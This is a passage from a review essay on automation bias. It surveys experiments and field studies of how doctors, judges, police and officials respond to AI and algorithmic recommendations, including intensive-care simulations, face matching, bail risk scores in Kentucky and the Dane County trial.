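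A more realistic experiment found that doctors could be good at rejecting dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a bedside chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a dose supposedly recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose automatically.

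Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues give a higher main figure, 92%, because they also count physicians who asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have rejected the advice. When the nurse followed a script arguing for an unsafe dose, physicians changed their minds only 5% of the time.

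The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how often physicians would stop bad advice. The contrast with the subtle errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that whether physicians catch a mistake depends heavily on how visible it is. A doctor is likely to notice ten times the usual dose but will find it much harder to question a wrong diagnosis that fits most of the symptoms. Human review may therefore work best against the most glaring errors, which automatic dose limits could also catch.

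Rejecting a recommendation is not the same as being unaffected by it. Festor and colleagues also measured how far physicians moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption):

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

This measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But the same proportional shift changes the dose more when the advice is extreme. A doctor who planned to give 100 millilitres an hour and moved a tenth of the way towards a recommendation of 150 would give 105, while the same shift towards a recommendation of 1,000 would result in 190. In principle, a doctor could therefore reject a dangerous recommendation and still give too much because of it.

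### How much experience protects

Experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice less often, as the very experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, has a cleaner comparison because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the software marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false marks, they did so in only seven. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

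With only 30 ratings per group, the result for the very experienced readers can't rule out a small effect. It also doesn't carry over to every task, since very experienced radiologists lost 37 points in the mammography experiment. An expert who can recognise a harmless blood vessel at a glance has little need of the software's opinion. Choosing between neighbouring categories on a mammogram may leave more doubt, so the software's suggestion may have more influence.

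Dermatologists with more years in the specialty were somewhat less likely to follow the system, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Those with up to five years of experience improved from 63.5% to 64.3%, and those with more than five years from 64.1% to 65.2%, with no significant difference between the groups. On this evidence, experience reduced the tool's influence but did not make people much better at telling good advice from bad. Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system were more likely to accept its advice, whether correct or wrong.

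In the intensive-care simulation, junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%). This suggests that inexperienced staff can partly compensate for what they don't know if someone senior is available, but a junior doctor alone on a night shift would not have that protection.

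### Explanations

A natural remedy is to show clinicians why a tool reached its conclusion, which should help them spot a bad one. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians, who judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the prediction.

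Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, so the explanations gave no clear protection. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. As with the dermatologists, bad advice lowered accuracy more per case than good advice raised it.

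A clinician benefits from a highlighted X-ray only if they look at the highlighting, realise that the area has no bearing on the disease, and conclude that the prediction is unreliable. The intensive-care simulation offers some evidence on the first step. Festor and colleagues provided four kinds of explanation, such as the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation, and used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones. But when a recommendation was unsafe, they did not look more at the explanations or return more often to the patient's chart and monitor.

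The researchers had written these explanations for a fictitious system, and the physicians may have seen no need for them when a dose was obviously extreme. Even so, the result weakens the idea that explanations prompt people to investigate. Liu and colleagues, reviewing other work, add that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Better explanations might do more, but a provider cannot assume that displaying reasons will make the doctor's review effective.

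### From the vignette to the ward

These experiments can establish cause. When researchers randomly assign physicians to flawed or unaltered advice, a consistent difference between the groups can be attributed to the advice. Hospital records rarely allow that conclusion, because doctors may use a tool more on difficult patients, and a hospital that buys one may change its staffing at the same time.

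The experiments cannot show how often wrong advice occurs in practice, because the researchers choose how much of the advice is wrong. They have good reason to choose a high rate. If a tool were wrong in 1% of cases, a physician would have to review 300 cases to encounter three errors, and few would volunteer to review that many.

| Experiment | Cases with deliberately wrong advice | Unaided comparison |
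|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 50 (24%) | None |
| Qazi and colleagues, written diagnoses | 3 of 6 (50%) in the flawed-advice group | None |
| Choudhury and colleagues, primary-care cases | 11 of 21 (52%) | None |
| Festor and colleagues, simulated intensive care | 2 of 6 (33%) | Physician's first dose |
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 5 of 24 (21%) | Dermatologist's first answer |

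The harm in a hospital depends on both the accuracy lost when the tool's advice is wrong and how often the tool is wrong there. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 points and the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, the loss across all patients is 0.6 points, which good advice in the other 98% could easily outweigh. This calculation assumes that clinicians react to rare errors as they did to the frequent ones in the experiments. The vigilance research that Bainbridge cited gives some reason to expect that they would miss a larger share of rare errors.

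The stakes are also lower than in practice, because no patient suffers if a participant misreads a vignette and no court will ask the participant to explain the decision. Real responsibility might make clinicians check more carefully, or make them more afraid to depart from a recommendation on file. Time pressure could matter as much. The intensive-care physicians had none, whereas one of the two groups in the pilot with mostly nurses had 45 seconds per case, and neither condition is typical of a ward.

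A written vignette also gives the clinician all the facts at once. In a real consultation, the doctor decides what to ask, and early advice can affect which facts come to light. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised experiment from 2026, comes closer to this by giving physicians spoken AI suggestions while they interviewed a simulated patient. It too found signs of overreliance. A doctor who stops asking questions because the software has suggested a diagnosis early on may never collect the evidence that would contradict it, and a later reviewer would see notes that support the software's suggestion.

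Each of these experiments also covers only a short period of use, usually a single session. A hospital doctor who uses the same tool for years may learn that it is reliable for fractures but poor with children, or may gradually stop checking its advice. Only trials in live clinics, where the tool makes its ordinary mistakes, can show which happens.

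## Experiments with judges, police officers and public officials

Courts and public agencies often have no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis, so it is harder to tell from experiments whether a tool's influence on their decisions is helpful or harmful.

To measure accuracy, some researchers use old cases with a known outcome, which for bail means defendants whom a court released. Others choose a task with a definite answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. The rest measure only whether the advice changed the decision or how much people trusted it.

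### Risk scores and the defendant's race

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used US Justice Department records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% had missed a court date or been arrested again. Green and Chen used the records to build a risk tool similar to those American courts use. Its inputs were age, type of offence, and earlier missed court dates, arrests and convictions, but not race or gender.

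They then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, which did mention race and gender, and estimated the chance that each one would break the terms of release. A randomly chosen control group saw only the profiles, while the other group also saw the tool's estimate. Both groups judged defendants from the same pool of 500, so Green and Chen could calculate the tool's influence for each defendant. Their measure works like the one in the intensive-care simulation, except that it compares the average estimates of two groups instead of one doctor's first and final doses. If the average estimate is 30% without the tool and 40% with it, and the tool's own estimate is 50%, the influence is 0.5.

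The score raised participants' estimates 25.9% more for black defendants than for white ones. If it raised the estimate for a white defendant by 10 points, it would raise the estimate for a black defendant by about 12.6. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to depart from the score towards higher risk when the defendant was black. A tool that does not use race can still widen a racial gap, because the person who reads the score knows the defendant's race.

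Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to do. They were not strong predictors. A perfect prediction earned 8 cents, and the payment shrank with the square of the error. The average bonus for 25 predictions was $1.54. Answering "50%" every time would have earned $1.50, and answering "30%" every time would have earned about $1.58, assuming the 500 defendants offended or absconded at the same rate as the full group. Half the participants finished the task, including the tutorial, in 12 minutes or less. So their failure to improve on the score is weak evidence about what an experienced judge could do with a full file.

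A score can also change how people respond to a given level of risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 2,140 lay participants made decisions as well as predictions. In bail cases, participants who saw risk scores reacted more sharply to increases in the risk they perceived, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In decisions on government loans, the scores made participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Both effects are modest, but they mean that a score can improve someone's predictions and still push the decision away from what the policy intended, since decisions on bail and public loans are supposed to weigh risk against liberty or need.

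In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written sentencing case. They varied whether the defendant was poor or better off and whether the file contained a risk assessment. With the assessment, judges became less likely to imprison the better-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Averaging the results for both defendants would have hidden much of this effect because the shifts ran in opposite directions. The case was hypothetical, so the judges' decisions sent nobody to prison and led to no appeals.

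### Matching faces

Police and border officers often have to decide whether two photographs show the same person after software has produced a result. People comparing photographs of strangers make errors more than 10% of the time.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to compare pairs of similar-looking faces on paper. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". A control group saw only the faces. The other volunteers also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer for one group and from a human for another. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels gave no useful information overall.

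They still shifted people's ratings by a full step, the distance between "not sure" and "somewhat certain this is the same person". Volunteers trusted computers more than humans to identify people, yet both sources had the same effect.

Howard and colleagues then used signal detection theory to examine how the labels did this. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells matching pairs from non-matching ones, from the threshold, which is how much resemblance the person needs before saying "same". The labels moved the threshold but left sensitivity unchanged. Volunteers seem to have looked at the faces as carefully as before but accepted weaker evidence for the answer they had been given.

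Telling officers to look more carefully would help with complacency but might do little to correct a changed decision threshold. However, the volunteers had no time limit and saw only a small set of faces, so attention could also fall over a full shift at a border post.

Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested whether people could improve on a good but imperfect face-matching system. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, participants did better with the simulated system than without it, but they never reached the accuracy of the system alone. In one version, the system erred only on pairs that people found easy, with human accuracy above 89%. Participants missed many of these errors, even though they should have been ideal for a reviewer to catch, and overruled many of the system's correct answers.

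In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when masks covered the faces. That may be sensible if the algorithm handles masked faces better than people do, but it also means that officers provide the least independent check on blurred or partly hidden faces, where a wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

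Automated matching can still be useful. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that it helps with rare mismatches, such as the occasional impostor in a long queue of genuine passport holders. A person who has approved hundreds of genuine passports may stop expecting a false one, a problem software does not have.

### Advice that fits what the official already thinks

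In the face-matching experiments, people moved towards whatever answer they saw, but experiments in public administration have found a more selective pattern. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both automation bias and what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

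Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second study, with 904 people, repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference to this effect.

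A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but selective adherence may also be weaker among officials than among the public.

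For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) invited about 400 serving police officers in the Netherlands, and 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose between two locations from which to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location would match police experience. Cash-machine robbers usually flee by fast car, for example, so a spot near the motorway matched police experience and one on the road into the next town did not.

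On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 on average when it matched police experience and 4.9 when it did not. Officers who trusted it more were also more likely to go where the system recommended. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought, rather than trusting AI blindly.

The data support a weaker version of that conclusion. Officers' trust in advice that contradicted their experience was still well above the middle of the scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, so the 0.4-point gap would raise an even chance of following it to roughly 52%, if nothing else mattered. The link between trust and following the advice was also barely statistically significant. Selten and colleagues' analysis left out a group that received no recommendation,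 so the results do not show how often the advice changed an officer's choice.

It can also be reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with your own judgement. Suppose an officer and a tool each pick the right one of two locations 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are right about 94% of the time when they agree, but each is right only half the time when they disagree, so the officer would be wrong to trust both kinds of advice equally. The teacher experiment is better evidence of bias because the researchers varied a teacher's ethnic background, which should not have affected how much weight the prediction deserved.

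Explanations did not help much here either. Selten and colleagues gave some officers a one-sentence reason for each recommendation, but this had no significant effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive-policing tool with retired police officers and lay users. Combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. No format led people to an appropriate level of trust in the tool. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe the aim for police work as relying on a tool without stubbornly rejecting or complacently accepting its advice. An explanation that only raises trust makes complacent acceptance more likely when the tool is wrong.

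### Why some studies find over-reliance and others do not

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by asking whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice, and found no difference. Howard and colleagues also found no difference between human and computer labels, but both clearly influenced people when compared with a group that saw no label. These results are compatible, because people may give too much weight to any answer they are shown, whether it comes from a computer or a person. The comparison with no score is the relevant one for a court deciding whether to print a risk score in the file.

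*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 1,592 members of the public, 143 (9.0%) followed incorrect advice, compared with 3.9% of the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

When a tool is usually right, its users can reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice simply because they see more correct advice, so the higher count does not show that under-reliance is the bigger problem. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its users reject a quarter of the correct recommendations and accept 60% of the wrong ones. They will reject correct advice 20 times and follow wrong advice 12 times. The cadets' lower figure is encouraging, but cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and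 they were not similarly better at accepting good advice.

Working conditions may explain some of the rest. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduced it. It lists elected judges among the people to whom the second finding could apply. But accountability could also increase over-reliance, as when a judge follows a "high" flag for fear of blame. Having to explain their reasoning probably encourages people to check, whereas being punished for one kind of mistake encourages them to avoid that kind.

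The experiments can hardly settle this, because they remove most of the accountability that officials face. A volunteer who misjudges a bail case loses a few cents. No lawyer challenges the score, no appeal court reviews the decision, and no newspaper reports the crime that a released defendant commits. Lay participants also lack the experience that might lead a judge or officer to notice a bad recommendation, or to dismiss a good one.

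These experiments did not test draft judgments written by language models. Such a draft already selects the facts and gives the reasons, which a judge using a risk score would still have to write. A judge who disagrees with the draft has to rewrite it, and may not notice an argument it leaves out. The medical trials with flawed chatbot advice suggest that judges could miss subtle errors, but those trials are only a rough guide because they tested doctors diagnosing written cases, while judges hear opposing parties.

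### Which errors get past the reviewer

People who use a tool only when it agrees with them are not rubber-stamping its recommendations. Selten and colleagues see some promise in this, because police officers who trust their own experience can overrule a faulty recommendation. But they also point out that officers will not correct an error that matches their own bias.

Suppose a tool for checking benefit claims wrongly flags 100 honest people for fraud, 50 of whom belong to a minority that officials tend to distrust. The officials clear only 10 of the minority claimants but 40 of the others. Sign-off has removed half the errors, and the 50 overrides in the log look like active supervision. But 40 of the 50 people still wrongly flagged belong to the minority, so its share of the errors has risen from 50% to 80%.

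The result is worse if the tool learned from the same officials' earlier decisions, because its errors will tend to resemble theirs. If 80 of the 100 people wrongly flagged belong to the minority and the officials behave as before, they will clear 16 from each group. That leaves 68 people wrongly flagged, 64 of them from the minority.

A second check helps to the extent that the two checkers make different mistakes. If a tool and an official are each wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1%. If they are wrong about the same people, both will be wrong in 10%, and the official will catch none of the tool's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that discretion can even make decisions worse, because people usually misjudge when to depart from a recommendation and can introduce new bias when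 they do. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments with lay participants, including those by Green and Chen, so it supports caution about relying on untested discretion more strongly than it supports conclusions about every court or agency.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory tool. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect.

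In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, replacing the discriminatory tool with a fair one reduced bias, but having a professional review the discriminatory tool's recommendations did not. The fair tool's success gives more reason for hope than the police experiment did, since Selten and colleagues doubted that a fair system could persuade officers whose judgement was biased. However, the Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending, and a recruiter may hold a view about a candidate less firmly than an officer holds one about how robbers escape.

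## Field studies in courts and hospitals

Field studies measure a tool's influence on decisions that have consequences, such as whether a defendant goes home or a radiologist finds a tumour in time. Researchers have less control than in an experiment with written cases, because they can't give a judge false scores about a real defendant. Their main difficulty is finding similar cases that people decided without the tool.

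A randomised trial creates that comparison by assigning cases at random. A court might show the judge a risk score in even-numbered cases and withhold it in odd-numbered ones.

In a natural experiment, a change in the rules or an accident of procedure determines which cases get a recommendation. Suppose a new law recommends release for low-risk defendants but makes no recommendation for high-risk ones. Release then rises from 40% to 55% in the low-risk group and from 10% to 13% in the high-risk group. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, 3 of the 15 percentage points reflect that trend and the other 12 are the effect of the recommendation. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It gives the wrong answer if something else changed at the same time for only one group, for example if the police stopped arresting people for minor offences.

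An override log cannot replace either comparison, because it contains no cases that the person decided without the tool. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered, but the recommendation still increased the number of lenient decisions by about half.

### A default for Kentucky's judges

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. By the spring of 2011 the tool was a checklist. A court officer interviewed the arrested person, added up points for things like missed court dates and pending cases, and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could mention the level but not the points, and the judge decided on bail within a few minutes.

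House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, changed this procedure. Officers now had to report the risk level, which had been optional. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges had to give a reason for overriding this default, but saying "flight risk" on the phone was enough. High-risk defendants got no recommendation.

The legislature set this default far from existing practice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. To match that rate, the law would have had to recommend leniency below 4 points instead of below 14. Both cut-offs use the same scores, so choosing between them meant deciding how many people should have to pay for their release, which the scores' accuracy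 could not settle.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published the first major study of the law in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reports her finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that releases overall rose by only 4 points, compared with the 37 points they would have expected if judges had followed the recommendations. Some of the people judges now released without bail would presumably have paid and gone home anyway, which would help explain the gap between 13 and 4.

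By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The tool would have appeared much more influential in an evaluation in late 2011 than in one in 2016.

Stevenson's study mainly follows outcomes over time, so it can't easily separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of other changes. The law was about 150 pages long, and another part of it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of defendants. Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 checklist in mid-2013, so the drift back to old habits took place under more than one tool.

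### Separating the default from the score

Albright used the same law to ask, more narrowly, whether a recommendation based on risk levels changes anything when judges already know those levels. It shouldn't if its only effect is to inform them.

Her data cover about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. She excluded offences that the policing change could have affected, and compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law. The law raised the rate of release without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%.

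After the change, judges granted lenient bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended it and overrode the recommendation in the rest. Without it, about 15 in every 100 of those defendants would have received a harsher decision, so a manager who saw an override rate near 50% would be wrong to conclude that judges were ignoring the recommendation.

Some of the 15 percentage points could come from the other change, since judges who had never asked for the risk level now heard it in every case. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off at a risk score of 14. After the law, moving from high to moderate risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, it raised the chance by 6.5 points, because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because defendants just above the cut-off more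 often had an earlier felony conviction. The difference of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%, since defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail only 16% of the time.

Even that figure may be too high if some judges weren't using the levels before the law. Albright estimated how often judges had used them by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After the law, the effect of being labelled "low" rather than "moderate" was 9.9 points. Before the law, it was 2.0 points smaller, which suggests that judges had used the level in about 80% of decisions.

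The full adjustment takes a little algebra. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label at the upper cut-off, F the effect of the felony convictions, and ω the share of cases in which judges used the level before the law:

after the law: R + L + F = 12.7

before the law: ωL + F = 6.5

difference: R + (1 − ω)L = 6.2

With ω at 0.8, L is largest, at about 8 points, if the felony convictions had no effect, and R is then about 4.6. If the label had no effect, R is the full 6.2. These values of R are increases of 29% to 39% over the baseline of 16%, in line with Albright's published range of 30–40%. The range is less precise than it looks, because there were less than three months of data from before the law and the 2.0-point difference behind the 80% estimate was not statistically significant.

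A simpler check supports the result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so the judge learned almost nothing new from the label "low". Lenient bail still rose by about 15 points in this group.

Albright argues that judges followed the recommendation partly because it shielded them from blame. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone on the legislature's recommendation can point to the legislature if that person commits a crime. The formal model of recommendation-dependent preferences describes the same mechanism, and her study adds evidence from real decisions. But her results would look much the same if judges felt they ought to follow the law, or if some preferred not to have to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. The results show that the recommendation affected decisions beyond the information it provided, but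 they are weaker evidence of why.

Other natural experiments also suggest that recommendations influence officials' decisions. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. The errors were unrelated to what the defendant deserved, but errors in either direction still affected the sentence. She also cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the underlying risk predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

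### Unequal overrides

The law gave the same recommendation to every defendant with the same score, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In an earlier draft of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated that the recommendation increased the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates, but afterwards the rates differed by about 10 percentage points.

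The scores explain only part of the difference in how often Black and white defendants received lenient bail. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if the recommendation had decided every case, they would have received lenient bail 3.3 percentage points less often than white defendants. In practice they received it 9.3 points less often. Most of the additional gap came from judges' choices about when to depart from the default.

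The racial difference in the recommendation's effect does not necessarily mean that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. It shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant when Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all defendants, by about 4 points for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in their caseload.

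An invented example shows how this produces a gap. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 cases. The first judge's defendants are 5% Black, and the recommendation raises the rate of lenient bail by 18 percentage points for defendants of every race. The second judge's defendants are 30% Black, and the recommendation raises the rate by 8 points, again regardless of race. Neither judge distinguishes by race, but across both courts the average increase is about 13.8 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

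A court that checked each judge separately would find nothing wrong in this example. The cause of the real pattern is uncertain, because counties with more Black defendants may also differ in size, crime or how competitive their judicial elections are. Albright's 2025 version does not include race among its main results, so these figures deserve more caution than the overall effect of the recommendation. Stevenson had earlier reached a similar conclusion about geography, finding no remaining change in racial disparities after accounting for differences between courts.

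### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced the tool into sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to identify people convicted of non-violent offences whom judges could safely keep out of prison. In their full study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

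Age accounts for part of this disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less culpable. A judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score has overridden the tool, but may have understood the predicted risk and still decided that the person deserved less punishment.

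Counting such overrides as errors therefore assumes that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence. But they may not all be wise uses of discretion, since Albright cites the same study as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score.

Virginia did not assign the tool to cases at random, so Stevenson and Doleac's estimates depend on how well they allowed for other changes in sentencing. Independent research supports their finding that the tool's influence varied. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment, and the judges they surveyed were divided about whether it belonged in sentencing at all. The state average therefore combines courtrooms where the score mattered a good deal with others where it hardly mattered.

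### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, including the defendant's age but mostly criminal history. It does not use race or gender. It produces two six-point scores, for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A separate set of rules combines the scores with other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge can accept, modify or ignore.

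*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports a randomised trial of the PSA that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

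The PSA had little overall effect on these decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Some evidence suggests that judges given the PSA became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it classified as risky. If that pattern is real, the opposite effects partly cancelled out, and the small average understates how many decisions changed, as it did in the sentencing experiment with rich and poor defendants.

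A gain in accuracy is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues partly solved this problem with the random assignment. It makes the two groups alike, so both should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond.

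Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, with the same number who would behave well. Without the PSA, judges give 700 of them a signature bond, and 550 behave well while 150 do not. With it, they give 720 a signature bond, and 568 behave well while 152 do not. The judges with the PSA therefore impose cash bail unnecessarily on 18 fewer people, but give a signature bond to 2 more who do not behave well. They make 16 fewer errors in total, although nobody knows exactly which of the people given cash bail would have behaved well.

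In the trial, the PSA's recommendations did not improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that decisions would be less accurate if either the PSA's recommendation or a large language model replaced the judge.

A trial in one county cannot rule out a moderate effect elsewhere. The analysis reduced the judge's options to two, leaving out conditions such as drug testing and monitoring, and a person given cash bail might still pay it and go home. The trial may also understate the PSA's influence, because a judge who sees the PSA in every other case may learn what it usually recommends and apply that knowledge to the cases without it.

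### When judges override

A tool that leaves decisions mostly unchanged could still be useful if judges departed from it in the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether bail judges did. They were missing the same information as the researchers in Dane County, so they used differences between judges. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a lenient judge releases people whom a stricter colleague would have detained, and the behaviour of those people helps to estimate how the stricter judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

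About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than random choice. The other 10% outperformed it. Banning overrides would lose the better decisions of that 10%, but on this evidence, most judges cannot be relied on to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

The algorithm did worse than the judges in the Dane County trial, but that trial tested something different. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges with an algorithm that released the same proportion of defendants, so they were testing whether the judges or the algorithm made better choices about whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including the rules for how much risk should lead to cash bail. A tool can rank defendants well and still perform badly if those rules are too strict.

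Both studies also measure success by whether defendants misbehave before trial. A judge may be applying the law properly when she releases a slightly riskier defendant who is the only carer for a small child, but this measure would count the override as a mistake. Judges' overrides are also sometimes influenced by events outside the case. Albright reports that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also found that judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

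The court evidence is rather old, and nearly all of it concerns simple points-based scores. Kentucky's law dates from 2011, Virginia's tool from the early 2000s and the Dane County trial from 2017. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, in which the researchers could see all the information that judges had when they decided. That should make it easier to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone. In *Man and Machine*, a literature review on courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This evidence is of little use for judging the effects of software that drafts rulings.

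### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

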